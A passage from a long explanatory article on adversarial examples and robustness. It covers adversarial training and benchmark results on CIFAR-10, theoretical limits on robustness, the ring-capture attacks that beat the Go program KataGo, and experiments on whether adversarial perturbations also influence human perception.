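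Salvatore and colleagues had predicted both trends, but robustness itself could also cause them. A robust network changes its answer only after a large change to the input, and this probably holds for noise images too. The search then has to move each sample a long way, which increases the distance and adds large variations that outweigh the original noise.

The participation ratio is very sensitive to such additions. Suppose the samples keep their starting noise, with a variance of 1/12 in each of 3,072 directions, and the search adds a variance of 5 in ten of them. The variances then sum to 306 and their squares to about 280, so the participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 335. That is not far above the figure for the most robust networks, even though these samples still vary in every direction at least as much as before.

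The confidence threshold complicates the comparison further. On CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, robust networks typically have a confidence of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often reach 95% or more. With a threshold of 0.9, the perceptual manifold of a robust network probably leaves out most real photographs of the class, and the search has to find images that the network classifies with higher confidence than it normally reaches.

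In one robust network, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, some of the samples for dog, horse and deer were recognisable as these animals. The participation ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140, and samples from regions with much higher ratios looked like noise. Although the robust networks' regions had become narrower, the directions in which their samples varied most were hardly more similar to those of natural images than would be expected by chance.

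The team concludes that a network can't become robust unless the dimension of its perceptual manifolds falls to that of human concepts. The link may be looser, because one of their own networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, compared with zero for the standard network, yet its participation ratio for frogs was 3,016, almost the maximum. For dogs it was 1,397. Much of the gain in robustness can evidently come before the estimated dimension falls far. None of the 18 networks was trained with an explicit term for reducing this dimension. Training a network with such a term, but without adversarial examples, would test more directly whether narrower regions make a network robust.

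## Training for robustness on CIFAR-10 and what it costs

If adversarial examples exist because standard training minimises only the average loss on unaltered images, training with a different objective should remove them. Researchers have tested this on CIFAR-10 since 2017, usually with an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The best robust accuracy has risen from zero to about 74%, so the objective matters a great deal. But even the best network still misclassifies about a quarter of test images, either unaltered or after some change within that limit.

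### Minimising the worst-case loss

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced the average loss of standard training with an average of worst cases:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary function fitting. One training step on CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
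2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack every image with seven steps of PGD from a random starting point.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images and their original labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the altered images.

The parameters change between one use of an image and the next, so the computer has to generate a new attack each time, which makes training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a standard one.

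Step 3 treats the perturbation δ as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ maximises it exactly. At a maximum, no tiny permitted shift in δ raises the loss appreciably, so only the parameters' direct effect on the loss matters. But a network of rectified linear units doesn't have a smooth loss, and seven steps of PGD don't find an exact maximum. Mądry's team relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on altered training images fell steadily.

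For a linear classifier with two classes, we can solve the inner problem exactly. If the label y is +1 or −1, the worst perturbation lowers the score y(w · x + b) by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so adversarial training is standard training with every score reduced by that amount. If the pixel values vary independently, giving weight to a pixel value whose averages in the two classes differ by less than 2ε now does more harm than good, however reliably that value predicts the label. The new objective therefore discourages non-robust features.

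The method worked only with large networks and strong attacks. When Mądry's team trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although standard training could make them accurate. The team argued that robustness requires a more complicated decision boundary because the boundary has to separate whole boxes around the training points, not just the points themselves. Training on single-step attacks failed at large budgets because the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces and had no resistance to PGD.

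On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. The CIFAR-10 network, with layers ten times wider than usual, classified only 45.8% of images correctly under attack.

### The record from 2018 to 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack and lowers a model's reported robust accuracy if someone finds a stronger attack. The table lists the best CIFAR-10 entry from selected years, with its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and robust accuracy.

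| Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

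Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 and by only 8 in the next four years. A copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 has no entry newer than 2024. The runner-up, MeanSparse, modifies the record network after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

Much of the progress in robustness came from additional training data. In late 2020, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for one architecture was 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10%. Later teams replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models. Model size also mattered. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best models are often very large ones that industrial laboratories trained with a lot of compute.

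New training methods have contributed less, at least in recent years. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists results for many methods on the same small network. A method from 2020 reached 50.09% robust accuracy and 81.11% clean accuracy, and one from 2025 reached 50.75% and 82.27%.

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reported a higher figure, 76.63% robust accuracy, for a network with no adversarial training. The network's answers are partly random, so the attack has to average its gradients over 20 runs. The developers ran the test themselves, and the figure can't be compared with the others because RobustBench excludes models that use randomness. The result should be treated with caution because attackers could get past earlier randomised defences by adapting to them, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training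 and the Blind-Spot Attack*.

Training for robustness has also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with models from standard training. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 12.0 percentage points below that of the best standard model, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points below that of standard models with the same or a similar architecture. The record network of 2024 still misclassifies about 6.3% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best standard model.

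Robust networks should lose some accuracy if they have to give up useful non-robust features. Ilyas suggests in Communications of the ACM that the lower accuracy may be a fairer estimate of how well a network does when we expect it to use the features people use. The record network of 2018 was 12.4 points below the 99.5% mark, and the record network of 2024 was 5.8 points below it, so part of the early loss came from too little data or too small a network.

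CIFAR-10 is also an easy case. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but 100 classes, and the best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson's team wanted to know whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of different quality. To the results they fitted a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

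L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, which leaves E as the lowest loss that scaling can reach. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it and had been trained on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, then reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old network, which had 267 million parameters. A larger run produced the record of 73.71%.

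The long-range prediction was less encouraging. For perfect synthetic images, one version of the formula gives a loss of 0.53 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, several thousand times the computation used for the record. The constant E accounts for 0.48 of that loss. The team's accuracy curves level off near 90%, and getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

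These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the data. The largest training runs used a little over 10²¹ operations, about nine orders of magnitude fewer than the estimated 10³⁰. The team also used only one training recipe and one type of network, varying only its size, so a better architecture or method might follow a different curve. Still, the fit shows that scaling up the methods of 2024 took a lot of compute to gain a few points. Recent work on language models likewise finds that size alone does not reliably make them robust.

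### Permitted changes that alter the picture

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, that the training method is inadequate, or that some of the test images have no right answer. To check the last possibility, three members of Bartoldson's team sorted the 2,629 altered test images that the record network got wrong into the ten classes. They also had GPT-4, then a leading AI model, classify the images. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too.

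People did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals. If we assume they would have recognised every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of the 2,629 images.

The team counted an image as valid if two of the four testers chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In some, the object had become too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most testers made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the object into one of another class. Changing each colour value by at most eight levels can evidently alter what a small picture shows, especially when the attack has to overcome a robust network.

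The benchmark therefore slightly understates how well the network does. With the invalid images removed, its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The remaining 1,902 errors are on pictures that people could still recognise. The network gets 632 of the 10,000 test images wrong without any attack, so at least 1,270 of these errors are adversarial examples that it classified correctly before the attack.

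The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. There were only three testers, all from the same team, and the attack targeted one network. An attack on another network might change the images differently and so produce a different number of invalid ones.

### The cost in data

Theorists have proposed several reasons why a robust classifier is harder to train than an accurate one. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classifiers can need many more training examples, even when each class follows a simple Gaussian distribution (summarised in Zhang and colleagues).

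An example shows how the gap arises. Suppose each input has 3,072 coordinates, each with a mean of 1 in class +1 and −1 in the other class, and a standard deviation of 5 in both. The sign of the coordinates' sum gives the right class almost every time. This remains true under an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.25, which can move the average sum only a quarter of the way to zero, so a robust classifier exists.

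Suppose a learner does not know the means and uses a single training example from class +1 as its list of weights. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise averages out over 3,072 coordinates, so the classifier labels about 98% of new inputs correctly. Under attack, its accuracy falls to about 50%, because the attacker's largest shift grows with the total size of the weights, and the noise makes that total about four times as large as with the ideal weights. If the learner averages four examples instead of one, the noise halves and accuracy under attack rises to about 97%.

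Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the number needed for robustness grows with the variance, σ². One example is enough for good clean accuracy as long as σ² stays below a small multiple of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The number needed for robustness can therefore grow roughly as √d while one is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt's team proved that no learning method can shrink this gap by more than a logarithmic factor.

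The theorem holds for particular artificial distributions, and nobody knows how much of it applies to photographs. But the gains from extra images on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a shortage of data being part of the problem.

### The cost in parameters

The law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021, concerns the size of the network. Suppose a function with p adjustable parameters fits n training examples of d numbers each so closely that it also fits some of the random noise in their labels. If inputs have a typical length of 1, the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches distances, must be at least about

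√(nd/p)

The reason is concentration of measure. If the inputs are spread out as evenly as points on a high-dimensional sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant K has nearly the same value almost everywhere, typically varying by only K/√d. Leaving constants aside, the chance that any one such function matches random noise at n points is about e^(−nd/K²). With p parameters, there are roughly e^p different functions to choose from. One of them can be expected to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/K², and rearranging this gives the law.

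CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network would need about that many parameters to fit the noise smoothly, although far fewer are enough to fit the labels. A network with only nd/100 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant at least ten times as large.

The law sets a minimum number of parameters for a smooth network, but a network that large isn't necessarily smooth. The law also assumes that the inputs are concentrated in pixel space, and photographs probably aren't. If they vary along only about 20 dimensions, as the nearest-neighbour estimates for CIFAR-10 suggest, and the argument applies within those dimensions, nd falls from 154 million to 1 million. The network that reached 71.59% had 79 million parameters but trained on some 300 million images, for which nd is close to a trillion. This doesn't contradict the law, which doesn't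 apply to a network that leaves the label noise unfitted.

### The cost in computation

Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier might take too long. Bubeck and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples identifies it, but no efficient algorithm of a certain kind can find it. Zhang and colleagues say the proof applies to statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from estimated averages over the data. Gradient descent is largely of this type, since each gradient is an average over examples. A related proof covers all efficient algorithms but relies on a standard assumption from cryptography.

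In one hypothetical task of this kind, each input contains its label twice. The first copy is a single unencrypted number, which an attacker can change. The second is a long encrypted message with enough repetition for the label to survive small changes. A learner can quickly find a rule that reads the number and is always right on unaltered inputs. A rule that decrypts the message would be robust, but finding it from examples would require breaking the encryption.

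This proves that computation can be the obstacle in some cases, but photographs may not be one of them. Nothing suggests that the robust features of a cat are encrypted, and people learn to use them. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also finds partly robust networks in a feasible amount of time.

### Natural images far from the training data

The min-max objective constrains a network only on inputs within 8/255 of a training image in every pixel value. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than that in some pixel value, so the neighbourhood of a test image lies outside the constrained regions. Robustness on test images therefore depends on generalisation, just as clean accuracy does.

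Zhang and colleagues tested how far it extends. They passed images through a network to obtain a list of features h(x), then measured the average distance from each test image to its k nearest training images:

D(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖h(x) − h(xⱼ)‖

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was less robust on test images that were farther from the training set. On MNIST, most test digits were close to the training set, and the network was robust on most of them.

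The team then moved digits away from the training data on purpose, by changing every pixel value in the same way:

x′ = αx + β

Here pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, α is close to 1 and β is close to 0. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, black becomes slightly lighter and white slightly darker. People can easily read the altered digits, and the networks still classified them about as accurately as before. But an attack could now find adversarial examples with small perturbations, so the networks seemed to have lost much of their robustness. The same happened to networks trained with a mathematical guarantee, because training optimised the guarantee only for the training images.

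Zhang's team named this a "blind-spot attack". These blind spots differ slightly from those described in 2013, because the network classifies the starting image correctly but misclassifies some images near it. The attacker makes two changes, and the first may exceed the budget, so the result does not contradict the network's measured robust accuracy. It shows that robustness learned from one set of images can fail on others that look almost the same.

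The team also wrote that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. This nearly restates the network's robust accuracy, which was below 50%. The link with distance is better evidence. However, images with unusual features may simply be harder to classify, in which case distance would indicate difficulty rather than cause it.

### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training gives little protection against input changes that were not part of the training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3. It stayed accurate up to that size, but its accuracy fell sharply for changes slightly larger.

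Changing the norm has a similar effect. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its range, or about 127 levels, which is 16 times the usual L∞ limit. Rotations, shifts and changes of colour can exceed both budgets. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that on MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that combines many kinds of attack, accuracy was below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst kind for each model.

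An obvious remedy is to add more kinds of change to the inner maximisation, but someone first has to list them, using their own knowledge of which changes to a picture of a cat still leave it a picture of a cat. The training objective then covers only the changes on that list.

### Networks that ignore changes that matter

A budget can also allow changes that alter the correct label. Suppose that a faint but visible stroke with a brightness of 0.25 turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 0.3 trains the network to classify both images as 1, and the more successful the training is, the less the stroke affects the network's output.

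According to Communications of the ACM, Jacobsen and colleagues found that completely different images could lead to the same prediction, a problem researchers call excessive invariance, and adversarially trained networks seemed more prone to it. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that there is a trade-off: training a network to resist small changes that leave the class the same can make it worse at noticing small changes that alter the class.

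The usual measure of robust accuracy can reward this failure, because it counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label, even when the altered picture shows something else. On the 727 CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson's testers could no longer match to their labels, a network could raise its score only by giving the original labels.

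## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, the rules determine the correct answer, whereas an attack on a photograph can change what the picture shows and make the correct answer unclear. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Every position therefore has a correct result under perfect play, although nobody can compute it for most positions.

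KataGo, an open-source Go program, is far stronger than any human, but it loses most of its games against a program that human beginners can beat.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer explains that its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a set of plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. KataGo then uses search to improve on these first guesses. It builds a tree of possible continuations, concentrating on moves the network rates highly, and uses the network's estimates for later positions to revise its estimate for the current one. Each round of search is called a visit. With one visit per move, KataGo relies on the network alone.

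The training data come from self-play, in which KataGo plays against itself. Leaving out some extra terms that speed up learning, the objective is

minimise over θ: average over self-play positions s of [ loss of p(s) against π + loss of v(s) against z ]

Here p(s) is the network's probability for each move, π is the search's distribution over moves, v(s) is the estimated chance of winning, and z is the game's actual result. This is function fitting, but the dataset changes as the network improves, because the search finds better moves and the games reach new positions.

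### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or "adversary", against KataGo's strongest network at the time. They estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it searches with more than about 128 visits per move.

The adversary started from random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but could not see its parameters or gradients. An untrained program would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the adversary first trained against early versions without search, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

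The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The team blocked this with a hard-coded rule and repeated the training. The second adversary, trained with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, found a different weakness. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary (%) |
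|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because each covers only 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. A novice on Wang's team beat the adversary, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

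### Rings of stones

The adversary first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. For much of this time, KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, such as capturing the small group inside it. But its network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

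A strong player on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs that it had never played in training. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. People using the ring strategy have beaten both programs and several others.

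Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that the network may count the same liberties several times when a group forms a ring. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a group's liberties has to travel along the stones from layer to layer. In a group without loops, the network could add up what arrives from each branch, but in a ring the same information can come round again. The network might then rate a ring with three liberties as being as safe as a group with nine. KataGo also receives liberty counts as part of its input, so the double counting would have to arise later, when the network estimates how safe the group is.

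Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. Wang's team compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but left the best moves the same and the score within a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26, the activations of a few channels differed strongly across the whole board, and earlier layers had no comparable pattern. When the ring was already broken in both positions, these channels showed nothing unusual. The experiment shows that the network responds to the ring itself, but not how the mistake arises, and the team cautions that it may originate in another layer.

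### How much search can correct

Search can correct the network because it reaches later positions, where the danger is easier to recognise. To test this, Wang's team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 100,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in five of the ten positions, and with 500,000 it did so in eight.

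The adversary can partly counter deeper search by setting longer traps. In a sample of 25 games against a version of KataGo with little search, the ring could be captured an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. In 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. If each player had ten plausible moves at every turn, there would be a million sequences of six moves and 100 million of eight. KataGo examines only a selection of these, and the network that misjudges the ring also guides the selection. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion.

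### Three attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with a ring attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against a new network with search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

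In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table gives the adversary's total training computation as a percentage of the defended program's.

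| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's method | Games won by the adversary (%) | Relative computation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91 | 6 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65 | 13 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75 | 9 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | Ring | 81 | 5 |
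| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | Ring | 59 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | Ring | 42 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78 | 467 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack weakens as KataGo searches more. The defended programs had learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, but each new ring attack used a slightly different shape. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variants about equally easy to handle and that an amateur can defend against them almost every time.

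Nine rounds of training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. The original network won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits. The lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 may result from giving up non-robust features, but KataGo's loss of strength must come from the training method or the network, because a perfect Go player would be both strong and robust.

The transformer result is evidence that convolution is not the only cause of the vulnerability. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The new adversary used 2,632 GPU-days of computation, while the transformer, whose training was short, used 563. Adapting the adversary took only about 410 of its GPU-days.

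Architecture seems to affect the size of the error. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from Wang's team, the mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. They did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and such an adversary might do better.

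Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. But the two networks in Ju's comparison learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still had trouble with rings. Self-play is therefore probably not necessary for the weakness. Rings are rare in normal games, whether humans or programs play them, which could explain why networks trained on either kind of game make these errors.

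### Wrong results and missing positions

Some explanations for errors on photographs don't apply here. No person labelled KataGo's self-play positions, so human labelling mistakes can't have caused the blind spot. Every stone is visible and every move is legal, so the attack doesn't rely on changes too small to see.

The training targets can still be wrong. The network learns from the results of KataGo's games against itself. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe for both players, both may leave it alone, and the result then appears to confirm the error. Wang's team built a position without a ring that black can always win with a simple strategy. When KataGo played both sides, black lost 40% of the time, so a network trained on those games would learn from the wrong winner in each of those losses.

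Better training targets help in small games that computers can solve exactly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studies programs similar to KataGo on Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a rectangular grid and try to avoid the last square. The programs played strongly but persistently fell short of perfect play, and training with exact solutions substantially reduced the gap. But wrong targets can't fully explain the ring attacks. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the training games were against adversaries that could capture rings, so KataGo's training data included the consequences of its mistakes.

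Arguably, self-play still fits a function to the positions it happens to visit, and rings were missing from the data. An idealised form of self-play would converge on a strategy no opponent could exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu notes that ordinary self-play makes a program very good at ordinary games. When he found that modern programs all failed on one unusual problem, he trained KataGo on that problem alone for a week.

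Two results support this view. Training on a small share of games with rings was enough to defeat the original adversary. The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a similar case. Earlier programs had misplayed a complicated opening, which KataGo learned from hand-made positions. The transformer's training data lacked those positions, and the old weakness seems to have reappeared.

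The passing attack also shows that a network can learn to evaluate such positions. One move before the end, KataGo's network predicted on average that KataGo would win by about 135 points, but it was about to lose by 86. The adversary's much smaller network had trained on these positions, and its typical error was under two points.

Missing training data explains KataGo's misjudgment of rings in 2022 better than it explains the later failures. By the end of the nine-round experiment, the network had trained on many ring attacks, but a new variant still beat it. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the others, whereas the network seems to have learned something narrower from its examples. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as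 much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

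## Experiments on whether people can be fooled too

Adversarial examples suggest that networks have learned the wrong function mainly because people don't make the same errors. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, a study of brain-inspired networks, still describes the fragility of networks as being in "sharp contrast" to human vision. Three claims about people are easy to confuse here:

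- The perturbations that fool networks also bias people slightly.
- Larger, well-chosen perturbations can change what most people report seeing.
- People make no errors as close to natural images as the errors of standard networks.

Experiments support the claims that small perturbations slightly bias people's judgments and that larger ones affect them strongly. The contrast with networks depends on people making no errors on images close to natural ones, but nobody has shown this.

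### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used perturbations that fool many networks at once, because these are more likely to transfer to another network and so might also fool a person. They attacked ten ImageNet networks together, after adding a first layer to each that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. For the main trials, they kept only the images that fooled all ten.

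The perturbations had an L∞ limit of 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. People could notice changes of this size, but the team judged them too small to alter what an unhurried person would say the picture showed.

The 38 participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten patterns of random high-contrast noise. The short display makes people less accurate, so small effects are easier to measure. It also leaves the brain less time to feed information back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which the networks couldn't do.

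Any perturbation might cause errors simply by degrading the image. To control for this, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the image. The upright perturbations fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed those networks' answers on at most 1.5% of images.

People made more errors with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and puts the increase over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points. With cats and dogs, 22 of the 35 participants were less accurate on the upright version than on the upside-down one.

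Elsayed's team also ran trials in which neither button was correct. They might show an airplane altered so that a network would see a dog, and ask people whether it was a cat or a dog. These images had a slightly larger budget of 40/255 and had to fool at least seven of the ten networks. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the attack's target class more than half the time. Poor image quality alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

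The perturbation may still cause some of the extra errors by hiding useful details. When 50 other people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they got 13.5% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

### Choosing the more cat-like omelette

Veerabadran's team then tested whether smaller perturbations had an effect, using L∞ budgets between 2/255 and 16/255 and no time limit. Someone with time to look at an omelette will call it an omelette, even if a perturbation towards "cat" has slightly influenced them. The team therefore showed two altered copies of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like a cat. Google DeepMind (2024) illustrates the method with a pair of omelette pictures, one altered towards "truck" and the other towards "cat".

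The visible content is the same in both copies, so people can't use it to choose between them. Someone unaffected by the perturbations would agree with the network half the time. The table shows how far agreement exceeded 50% in three versions of the experiment, averaged over the four budgets.

| The two copies | Participants | Agreement above 50% (percentage points, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
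| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 |

The experiments used several classes, of which cats and trucks are examples. Each version has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the attack might only have made one cat sharper and the other blurrier. In the second, people might have chosen the more distorted copy, though a further test suggested that they didn't. The third rules out a general preference for one copy, because people's choices changed with the question. But its question is odd. The instructions also told participants that the team would compare their answers with a machine's, which may have encouraged them to look for faint clues.

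The effect on people is small. At the lowest budget in the third version, they agreed with the attack on 52% of trials. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were 50/50 guesses, it determined about 4% of all answers. A network not used to make the images agreed with the attack on 85.3% of trials, so by the same calculation the perturbation determined about 71% of its answers.

Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often predict how a machine would label images made to fool it, including images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses, which were easier because participants could use superficial features such as colour and had few answers to choose from. With better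 controls, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of those images had obvious patterns that a participant could reason about. The omelette experiment is stronger evidence because its two copies are nearly identical, although people may still have guessed from a faint texture.

Even if people guessed from texture, the perturbation would have to contain something they associate with cats. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, but it qualifies the idea that people are blind to them. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, but that networks give these patterns far more weight.

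### Larger changes found with robust networks

Both experiments used networks with standard training, except for one network that Elsayed's team used to check transfer. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations made with standard networks to those made with adversarially trained ones, and found that the choice of network made a large difference to the effect on people.

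The team recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no noise pattern afterwards, and participants then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The perturbations came from four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used PGD to push each picture either away from its own category or towards a chosen one.

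The pictures had 150,528 pixel values, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 norm. The team focused on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30, less than a quarter of that distance. Random perturbations of this size hardly affect people's error rates. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the version of the study with the supplementary data, reports error rates of 11.6% on unaltered pictures and 13.4% on randomly perturbed ones, a difference within the margin of error.

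Perturbations from the standard network also had almost no effect on people. But when the team used the network trained at a budget of 3 and allowed changes of length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same limit, did not raise the rate above its baseline.

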